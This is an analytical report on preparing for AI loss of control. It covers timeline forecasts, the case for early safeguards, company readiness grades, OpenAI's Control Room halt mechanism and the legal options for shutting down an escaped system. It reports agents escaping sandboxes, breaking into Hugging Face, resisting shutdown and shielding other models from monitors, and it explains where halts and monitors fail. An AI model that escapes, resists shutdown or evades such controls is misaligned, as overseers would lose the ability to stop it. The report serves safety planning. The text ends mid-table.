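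Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, does not think AI needs an industry-wide slowdown. In a post covered by ABC News in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he argued that every company already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to move at a safe pace, partly because it faces "significant liability" for harm. Meta had delayed its own Muse agent for several months without asking rivals to do the same. Zuckerberg also urged companies to use most of their computing power to serve users rather than to race towards self-improving AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, describes his position as close to that of Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips. Huang has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

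Liability gives companies an incentive to prevent harms that a court can trace to them and that they can afford to pay for. It works poorly for an irreversible loss of control, which could cost far more than any company owns. It also doesn't address Coxon's point that a company may knowingly take a risk because it expects a rival to take it anyway.

President Donald Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over on September 14. In a post quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and compared those fears to warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) adds that he claimed to be a sufficient guardrail himself and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. This was more a political position than a forecast, and it soon softened. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long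 as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

The business leaders' positions all suit their companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might preserve that lead. Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, makes the opposite point about Meta, which was trying to catch up and so stood to lose from a slowdown. Because both sides have a commercial interest, that interest can't settle which of them is right, but it is a reason to give more weight to evidence that outsiders have checked, such as METR's.

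Coxon had left the industry and so had less to gain, and Hubinger's admission was awkward for an employer about to seek investors. Both also have inside knowledge, which is most useful for judging how fast AI is improving. Todd found that even company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic about that. Inside knowledge is less useful for judging whether a more capable system would try to take control or whether governments could stop it. People who already worry about AI are more likely to take a job in alignment, so agreement among alignment researchers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among researchers chosen at random.

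### The positions compared

Few of these people are forecasting the same event, and several of their forecasts hold only if nobody slows AI development. Only Kokotajlo, Christiano and Mowshowitz give a view on when humans might lose control of AI.

| Person | Event | Date or probability | When said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
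| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | People lose control to misaligned AI | Probably within a couple of years, without a substantial slowdown | November 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year | November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | A little under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
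| Mowshowitz | Point of no return | Unlikely but realistic in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | Software-only singularity | 10% to 20% within three years | November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% within a decade | September 2026 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | *Asterisk*, issue 14 |
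| Timothy B. Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years; 10% to 20% never | *Asterisk*, issue 14 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Loss of control | No date; preventable with ordinary engineering and institutions | 2025 |
| Jean-Gabriel Ganascia | Growing dependence on AI | No date; a more concrete danger than a machine with its own will | 2026 |
| Donald Trump | AI takes over and destroys the world | "Hoax" | September 2026 |

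## The case for preparing before the date is known

Forecasts of when people might lose control of an AI system range from the next couple of years to never. The argument for preparing anyway has four premises.

1. The date is uncertain, and will probably stay uncertain until the event is close.
2. Safeguards have long lead times. A safeguard's lead time is how long people need to develop, install and rehearse it before they can rely on it.
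3. Failure may be irreversible, so people may not get a second attempt.
4. Warning may come late or not at all.

If all four are true, anyone who waits for a firm date will probably start too late. Whether to start now also depends on what the preparation costs.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, defends the first premise in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He argues that well-informed people disagree too widely about when AI will transform the world for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and that most of them are unsure themselves. His own median is 2038, with an 80% chance that the date falls between 3 and 100 years away. He compares officials who pick a convenient date to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He expects the uncertainty to last until it is too late for all but the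 bluntest responses.

The third premise applies only to the worst failures. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observes that societies usually adapt to a new technology's risks over time, as they did with road safety. That process depends on people surviving the early accidents, and they have survived every AI escape so far.

Those escapes were a warning, so they also weaken the fourth premise. But they don't show how many years remain before a system could survive a serious attempt to stop it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) says experts may not agree about such a danger until it is very close.

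### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a dangerous system will arrive within 5 years and a 50% chance that it will arrive within 10. Preparation takes 5 years. If work starts now, it finishes in year 5, which leaves a 30% chance that the system arrives first. If work starts in year 5, it finishes in year 10, and the chance is 50%. In general,

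risk added by waiting = F(w + L) − F(L)

where F(t) is the chance that the system arrives within t years, w is the length of the wait and L is the lead time. Here the added risk is 20 percentage points, the chance that the system arrives between years 5 and 10.

A forecaster who expects dangerous systems much later can have just as strong a reason to start now. Someone who gives a 5% chance of one arriving within 5 years and 25% within 10 also adds 20 percentage points of risk by waiting. Someone who gives 80% and 85% for the same periods adds only 5 points, and should look for safeguards that take months. Someone who is sure that no dangerous system will ever arrive has no reason to start.

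Early warning or faster preparation can make waiting safer. The table assumes that arrival is equally likely at any time between years 5 and 10, and that anyone waiting for an alarm starts preparing by year 5 even if no alarm has sounded.

| Plan | Chance of being caught unready within 10 years |
|---|---|
| Start now | 30% |
| Wait 5 years, then start | 50% |
| Wait for an alarm that always gives 5 years' notice | 30% |
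| Wait for an alarm that gives 5 years' notice but misses half of all dangers | 40% |
| Wait for an alarm that gives 2 years' notice | 50% |
| Wait 5 years, by which time preparation takes only 1 year | 34% |

If a perfect alarm gave long notice, waiting would be as safe as starting now and would avoid work that turns out to be unnecessary. Two years' notice helps only if people can prepare faster in an emergency than they had planned. If better tools cut preparation to a year, waiting adds only 4 percentage points to the risk. AI might speed up the writing of security software, but it is less likely to speed up the negotiation of a treaty. It might also make the danger arrive sooner.

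The value of starting early depends on how well the safeguards work. If the harm would cost $100 billion, starting now is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $10 billion, if being ready would prevent half of the harm, but only $200 million if it would prevent a hundredth.

### Which work to do first

Some work gains much more from an early start than other work, as *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) explains. The main reason to delay is what Ord calls nearsightedness. People know less about more distant dangers, so early work may address the wrong problem or duplicate what others would have done anyway. Four effects favour starting early.

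- Course setting: if a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more effort than a late one.
- Self-improvement: people and organisations that improve their skills early can use them for longer.
- Growth: early work can increase the amount of later work. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some projects have stages that must follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end does not make up for a late start.

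Serial depth, the need to do some tasks in sequence, is the effect closest to the premise that preparation needs lead time. It is also the effect Ord was least certain about. Examples from business suggested a timescale of a couple of years at most. A government has to write an emergency plan before rehearsing it, but that is a reason to start a few years ahead rather than decades ahead.

Ord guessed that research on a specific danger could be worth less than a tenth as much if done too early, while early work on growing the effort or setting its direction could be worth ten times as much. At the time, surveys suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, so Ord recommended spending the next decade mainly on building up people, money and influence, and leaving most specialist research until later. For anyone who now expects dangerous AI within a few years, the same reasoning favours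 working on specific safeguards now.

Ord's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* recommends preparing for both early and late arrival of transformative AI, because nobody knows how much time is left. Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance that AI will transform the world within five years, so a project that takes five years keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. Ord told Robert Wiblin in an interview that governments should hedge against AI arriving early while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years. A commenter on the forum version of the essay replied that most people should concentrate on the early dates, partly because work aimed at them usually stays useful if AI comes later, while the reverse is less often true.

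The commenter seems right about much of the engineering. If a company installs a good way to stop its agents in 2027 and maintains it, the company will probably still benefit from it in 2035. A treaty that takes effect in 2035 can't help before then, but nobody would negotiate it if everyone worked only on what they could finish quickly.

### Shorter "long" timelines and slow adaptation

Even people who expect advanced AI to take a long time now often give dates that once counted as early. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described this change in April 2025 in the newsletter *Rising Tide*. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought that extremely advanced AI might be only 10 or 20 years away, and they wanted to start preparing immediately because safety research and international agreements could take years or decades. People with "long" timelines saw no evidence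 that it would come within 30 years and considered preparation a waste of effort. By 2025, as Ord summarises Toner's essay, many people with long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 to 20 years. The argument for preparing immediately therefore now applies to their forecasts too.

The change is far from universal. A reader of Toner's essay reported that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed at the idea that AI would soon replace them.

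In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner explains why adaptation takes time. After a leading company builds a model with a dangerous ability, that ability becomes cheaper to reproduce, and soon many other people can have it. Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", in which society can prepare for something it knows is coming. For AI-assisted hacking, preparing could mean teaching critical infrastructure operators about the threat, helping them rework their security, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Many separate organisations would have to change how they work, which is slow even when everyone agrees on the goal.

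Toner limits this argument to misuse by people and is much less hopeful that adaptation will work against machines more capable than humans. The argument seems to apply to only some escapes. If the danger comes from copies of an open-weight model, defenders may have had time to study similar abilities in the leading companies' models. If an agent escapes from the company that first developed the ability, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, there may be no buffer.

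### Lessons from other emergencies

Governments already prepare for pandemics and terrorist attacks without knowing when they will happen. Wasil and colleagues use this work, along with cybersecurity, as a model for preparing for AI emergencies. They recommend preparing for threats that are plausible, even if far from certain. They describe a scenario, work out how the US government would detect and respond to it, and look for gaps.

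In Wasil and colleagues' loss of control scenario, a new AI system makes a company's research about ten times faster. The company's safety staff fear that the system may soon be able to hack out of its secure environment and copy itself to a remote data centre. Some employees are worried but don't know whom in government to contact. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, which would be useful whenever the emergency came and almost whatever kind of AI caused it. They also recommend regular drills and "triggers", which are signs that officials agree in advance will put a response plan into action.

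Triggers partly solve the problem of an unknown date. Officials who disagree about the forecast can still agree on what to do if they see a particular sign. A trigger might also have helped OpenAI in June 2026, when its on-call team decided not to stop a test after a security alert. But a trigger works only if somebody notices the sign early enough.

The comparison with other emergencies is weaker on probability, because planners can learn from many past pandemics and attacks but from no irreversible loss of control. It therefore supports modest measures, such as plans and drills, better than very demanding ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses nuclear non-proliferation to show how demanding such measures can become. Enforcing it has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

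Fear of such costs can also be a reason to prepare. According to an analysis in Lawfare, if civilian agencies can't respond to a future AI crisis, heavy-handed restrictions might be the only alternative.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start the research team Google Brain, made the best-known objection to early preparation. In a 2015 interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but both were too far away to work on productively.

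Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in reply in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thought the Mars analogy was misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies are investing heavily in more capable AI. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

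Unlike AI, an asteroid has a predictable arrival date. TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts another of Russell's analogies, which fits the uncertainty better. In it, an alien civilisation emails to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply.

Russell's reply deals with Ng's point about distance but not his point about productivity. The productivity point, which is similar to Ord's point about nearsightedness, was reasonable in 2015. Ng believed that human-level AI would require significantly different algorithms, and researchers had no general-purpose agents on which to test a safeguard, though they now have plenty.

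Andrew Ng still rejects warnings that AI could cause human extinction. In September 2026 he called them "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). In 2023 he had put the chance of AI causing human extinction at roughly one in 10 million over a century. In a world of about 8 billion people, that amounts to 800 expected deaths over the century, which would justify very little spending, whereas a 1% chance would amount to 80 million.

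If Ng's estimate is right, long lead times therefore can't justify preparing against extinction. The best reply is that Ng is far more confident than the evidence allows, given how badly experts and superforecasters have predicted AI progress. The estimate also covers only extinction. Break-ins by AI agents into other organisations' systems are a much smaller danger, but they have already happened, and many of the same safeguards would help against them.

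### Present harms and false confidence

Preparing for a future danger can take money and attention away from present ones. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported Ng's view that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the more serious issue of job losses. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (The Batch, 2023), he added that talk of extinction was scaring young people away from the field. Gary Marcus, who wants much stronger oversight of AI, also writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that the constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse.

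The best reply is that many safeguards address both kinds of harm. Limiting an agent's permissions makes it less likely to wipe a customer's database now and gives it fewer ways to escape later. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act already treats the two together, in a single paragraph that lists cyberattacks and major accidents alongside loss of control and models that copy themselves.

This reply has limits. An off switch doesn't help people who lose their jobs to AI, and research on containing a superintelligence does little for anyone harmed by AI today. Where the work doesn't overlap, funders have to choose, and if losing control is unlikely enough, the money would be better spent on reducing present harms.

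Preparation can also make people overconfident. OpenAI resumed testing in July 2026 after fixes that held for only a day. A company with an impressive shutdown plan might similarly release a system that it would otherwise have held back. If the plan failed, the preparation would have done more harm than good. Drills can reduce this risk by exposing a plan's faults before an emergency, but they can't fully reproduce a capable system that is trying to defeat the plan. Companies should therefore not take more risk because they have a safeguard until they have tested it under realistic conditions.

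Stix and colleagues warn that without a clear definition of loss of control, people may "cry wolf" over lesser events and make the real threat seem speculative. Ord has a similar worry about forecasts that name a single year. If that year passes without incident, the public may dismiss the whole subject, even if the forecaster had always considered later dates more likely.

### Building for the wrong kind of AI

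Safeguards designed now may not suit the AI that turns out to be dangerous. Ord notes that the technology, the leading companies and the governments in power could all be different by 2035. In the worked example, suppose preparation that starts now has a 40% chance of being useless. The chance of being caught unready within 10 years is then 30% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%, which is still lower than the 50% from waiting. If preparation has a 90% chance of being useless, the result is 48%, and starting early hardly helps.

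One way to reduce this risk is to choose safeguards that depend as little as possible on how the AI works. Stix and colleagues, for example, advise starting by limiting a system's opportunities. An operator might ask whether an agent needs access to email, and grant only the permissions its task requires. This advice makes sense for almost any design, though Stix and colleagues caution that a highly advanced system might manipulate people into giving it more access.

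The shutdown and containment research of 2012 to 2020 tests the objection, because most of it came before capable language models. Most of its technical solutions have proved a poor fit for these models. Utility indifference, which automatically adjusts a system's reward for being shut down, requires designers to control the system's goal directly, and they can't do that with a language model. The proofs about safe interruptibility don't show how to make today's models safe to interrupt, and the containment theorem doesn't help contain a particular system. In 2019, Russell still described the danger mainly as machines pursuing a fixed objective.

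Researchers reduced shutdown resistance in language models in 2025 and 2026 mainly by giving clearer instructions and adding a way to check who had sent a request. Neither method needed the earlier mathematics. Containment relies mostly on sandboxes, access controls and network monitoring, which come from ordinary computer security.

The early researchers' description of the problem has lasted better. They predicted that a system with an unfinished task could have a reason to resist shutdown, which is the most plausible explanation for much of what Palisade observed a decade later. In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues also listed what a safe system should do, including stopping on command and not manipulating the people who might give it. Researchers still use these requirements. In 2026, Biyani and colleagues tested stopping on command and named manipulation as a gap.

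Building a field has also worked, at least in one case. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. Ord chose this example because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how well such efforts usually go, but it fits the 2014 prediction that growing the field early would be more valuable than early research on specific solutions.

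This record is small, and nobody knows how quickly researchers starting in 2023 would have worked out the same requirements. They might have needed only months. Researchers today can also test safeguards on agents similar to the ones that have already escaped, which researchers in 2015 could not do. Work aimed at the next few years is therefore much less likely to be designed for the wrong kind of AI than work aimed at the 2040s.

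## How ready AI companies and researchers are

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also control the machines those systems run on, so they will usually have the first chance to stop one that misbehaves. To do that, a company has to notice the problem, decide to act, cut the system off, and find anything it left behind on other machines. Outside groups have mostly given companies low marks for their preparations, but they did so before OpenAI announced its most important changes, which it made after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

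### Grading what companies publish

The assessment closest to this subject came from Guidelight AI Standards in August 2026. It scored five companies from 0 to 5 on each of six practices, including having a containment plan. According to press reports, the average score for containment plans was 1.2. OpenAI scored 3, Google 2 and xAI 1, while Anthropic and Meta scored 0.

Guidelight graded only public evidence, so private plans earned no credit. Anthropic scored 0 but may still have a good private plan, and in July it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began reviewing them. OpenAI got the highest score only weeks after it had taken 12 days to start containing its own agents. Publishing a plan does not guarantee a fast response, but it lets outsiders look for gaps before an emergency.

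The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much broader. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent out a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades from A to F in the areas they knew best. They graded against fixed standards, so every company could have earned an A, and they decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades.

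The area most relevant to loss of control is "existential safety", which covers readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its indicators are a company's published strategy, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its own safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. The experts acknowledged some constructive attempts but judged them "entirely inadequate".

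The table compares the five companies that Guidelight assessed. The last three columns are from the Index.

| Company | Containment plan (Guidelight, 0 to 5) | Existential safety | Safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google | 2 | D | C | C |
| xAI | 1 | F | D | F |
| Anthropic | 0 | D+ | B- | C+ |
| Meta | 0 | F | C- | D+ |

Anthropic has the best overall grade but ties for the worst containment score. This is possible because the overall grade includes matters such as user privacy and watermarks on AI-generated content, which wouldn't help anyone stop an escaped agent. Companies also get credit for answering the Institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The existential safety grade excludes all of these but still combines research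 with practical control, so a company could raise it by funding more outside researchers without being able to stop an agent any faster.

No company scored above a D for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025). Two companies have since reached a D+. The grading panel is small and has a new member, so such a slight change could easily come from the graders rather than the companies.

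*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The companies published these frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The study used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These percentages measure how much of an established risk-management process a company has committed to in writing, not how likely its systems are to escape.

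The study and the Index both find the frameworks weak, but they are not fully independent. Both divide the subject into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The Institute took this structure from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' frameworks, and also used SaferAI's evidence. Their similar findings may therefore partly reflect a shared idea of what a good framework contains.

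That idea seems reasonable, though. The Index mainly criticizes some frameworks for lacking measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Vague rules are especially a problem in an emergency, when somebody has to decide quickly whether a warning is serious enough to interrupt expensive work.

### What outsiders cannot see

The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report. It also can't assess how much they spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Some secrecy is sensible, since detailed descriptions of a company's defences could help an intruder, or an AI agent with internet access, to defeat them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a company has a good private plan or no plan at all.

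Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public evidence alone isn't enough to determine how safe a company is, and that outside auditors need access to non-public information. An auditor could confirm that a containment plan exists, watch staff rehearse it, and publish a verdict without revealing the details. That verdict would be much more informative than a score based on published documents.

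METR's work in 2026 shows that companies will give outsiders this sort of access but keep a lot of control over what gets published. An audit is less reassuring if the company can choose which findings the public sees.

### Promises to pause

A company might respond to a dangerous model by pausing its development or release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of 12 company frameworks set conditions for halting plans to deploy a model. These commitments mainly protect the public from a release and do little about a model that gets out during testing, as an OpenAI model did in July.

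METR's comparison predates several 2026 revisions, which mostly weakened such promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the Institute wants the company to reverse that change.

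Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But their proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The companies haven't defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

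OpenAI then paused some of its work twice without waiting for anyone else. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model gets a higher score for better results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Its main reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking skills.

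The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had spent August strengthening the barriers between its models and the internet, so the incident was another sign that its containment was unreliable. The pause also suggested that the company had become more willing to stop.

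These pauses are a reason to doubt that the written pledges predict what companies will do. Both pauses lasted about two weeks or less and followed something that had already gone wrong, so they don't show that a company would do something harder, such as pausing for many months before any harm while competitors caught up. OpenAI has described its pause as costly. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company now wants developers to agree on capability limits and to show that their safeguards work before exceeding each one. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit or how a developer would pass the check.

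### How OpenAI's halt system works

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a kill switch for the company's research computers. Control Room is a central system that tracks jobs that run a model, such as training, evaluations and data processing, and it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model doing the job. If they detect a problem, they either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on how serious the problem looks. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job sends the servers a request to run the model, the servers check whether it still has permission and reject the request if Control Room has marked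 the job as stopped. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the servers briefly store recent permissions to avoid checking every request from scratch. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or anyone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers reject all requests that depend on it until it works again. This is a good design for a system that might resist shutdown, because an agent that disabled the switch would also cut off its own model. However, a technical fault in Control Room can interrupt OpenAI's most important research.

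A fast switch helps only after a person or monitoring program notices a problem. The table compares OpenAI's response to its agents' escape in July with the targets the company has announced since.

| Step | July 2026 | Later target |
|---|---|---|
| From escape to detection | 11 days | No stated target |
| From detection to a decision | About a day | Up to about an hour |
| From decision to halt | Included in the day above | 35 seconds |

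The hour in the table is made up of two 30-minute periods. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

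This rule may matter more than the 35-second halt. Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June OpenAI's on-call team needed a reason to stop one. In the slowest case that meets all three targets, the halt also takes only 35 seconds of a total delay of just over an hour, so making it instant would save about 1% of the time. A monitor that pauses a job directly could save far more, but there would be more false alarms.

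Detection caused most of the delay in July, and OpenAI has changed its monitoring too. The monitoring had concentrated on models that OpenAI's own staff used and on its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. By August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A competitor that skipped it could use that computing power for something else.

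### What the halt does not cover

Control Room covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. It does not cover customers' use of ChatGPT and other products. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI relies on separate measures for those products to withdraw a model or respond to an emergency.

Neither the halt nor unplugging a server undoes what an agent has already done. A stolen password, for example, keeps working until its owner changes it. The agent can also do more damage before the halt takes effect. If 1,200 agents, about as many as exchanged messages in July, each acted once every five seconds (a hypothetical rate), they could take 8,400 actions in 35 seconds. Somebody then has to work out what those actions were and warn the people affected.

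The switch also works only if the model requests authorization from OpenAI's servers, which a copy of the weights on someone else's hardware would not do. Control Room is therefore well suited to the kind of escape seen in 2026, in which agents acted on outside systems while still running on OpenAI's machines. It would not stop a system that could keep itself running elsewhere. To stop such a system, OpenAI would have to keep the weights from leaving its machines or get help from whoever controls the other machines.

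OpenAI's other main change is meant to prevent escapes. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and monitoring automatically stops the training if a model gets online anyway. The company also uses its strongest models to search for weaknesses in the barriers. In July, a flaw in one service was enough for a model to reach the internet. In response, OpenAI required in August that breaking into one job or supporting service should not be enough to get online.

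The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own. An unannounced drill with an outside auditor present would be a good way to test both the switch and the staff who decide when to use it.

### Anthropic, Google and the rest

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published a comparable figure for how quickly it can stop its research agents. This may reflect how open they are more than how ready they are. Anthropic's framework is the most detailed in the Index and includes commitments to outside audits. Google DeepMind has updated its framework to cover misaligned models and models used inside the company, which matters because a model can escape before it is released.

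Both companies, like OpenAI, have been clearer about what they will look for than about who can stop the work. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group. Executives may need the final say over a decision that could cost a company billions of dollars, but they are also under the most pressure to keep going. Letting on-call staff pause the work first, and executives decide later whether to resume, would reduce this problem.

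Other developers are less prepared. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai and the French company Mistral had not published safety frameworks, though Z.ai had some arrangements for responding to incidents. The experts had a summary of China's regulations when they graded the Chinese companies, because a company there may rely on government rules where an American one would write its own. They still called it "complete passivity" for a company to defer entirely to the government as its strategy for highly advanced AI.

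A central switch like Control Room would have limited use for companies that publish their models' weights, because it can't reach downloaded copies. Their main chance to stop a dangerous model from spreading is before they publish it, so testing matters even more for them than for companies that keep their weights private.

### What researchers can and cannot offer

Researchers have found easy ways to reduce shutdown resistance in today's agents, but nobody has a method that guarantees a more capable system will shut down when told to.

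The researchers working on this problem include people from rival companies and countries. Participants in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the Korea AI Safety Institute, the United Nations Development Programme and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, among others. The first edition, in 2025, divided the field's open problems into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after a system is in use. Agreeing on what to study is useful because an escaped agent can easily cross borders and a safeguard that works in one country will probably work in another, but it doesn't mean that the participants' employers have agreed to install any safeguards.

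Companies rely heavily on monitoring, the third of those areas, and experts on the Index's panel doubt that this is wise. They said of two popular methods, examining a model's internal workings and reading its written reasoning, that "detection is not prevention". The objection is fair for harm that happens within seconds or can't be undone. It is less persuasive for an escape like the one in July, which lasted days and which faster detection would have cut short. A bigger concern is that detection may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

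OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. This could help monitoring keep up, since human reviewers can't read everything that thousands of agents do. But models protected other models in the Berkeley experiments, so a company that uses one model to watch another should test whether the watcher reports misbehaviour even when its report will get the other model shut down.

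Researchers also lack an accepted way to show that a safeguard is good enough. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risks of a particular system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be as rigorous as a safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

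Suppose an engineer wants to show that a sandbox can contain AI agents, and last year's agents tried to break out 10,000 times and failed every time. That record is weaker evidence than it would be for a bridge or a valve, because a more capable agent may find a flaw that last year's agents could not. Engineers would have to repeat the tests with every new model, ideally before it is capable enough to escape, and they have less time to do this as companies release models more often.

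## How ready governments and infrastructure are

A company can stop an AI system running on its own machines if it notices the problem and is willing to act. Governments matter most when the company fails to do this, or when the system runs on somebody else's hardware. Colgan and colleagues at Brown University examined what American officials could do in those situations. They concluded in October 2026 that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off a data centre's electricity at short notice, and that most of the faster options depend on private companies.

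### From monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues list six responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control, ranging from the most precise to the bluntest and most expensive.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer, or the firm using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network and cancel its passwords and accounts | Developer, cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
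| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
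| 6. Cut the grid power | Electricity utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers outside the United States |

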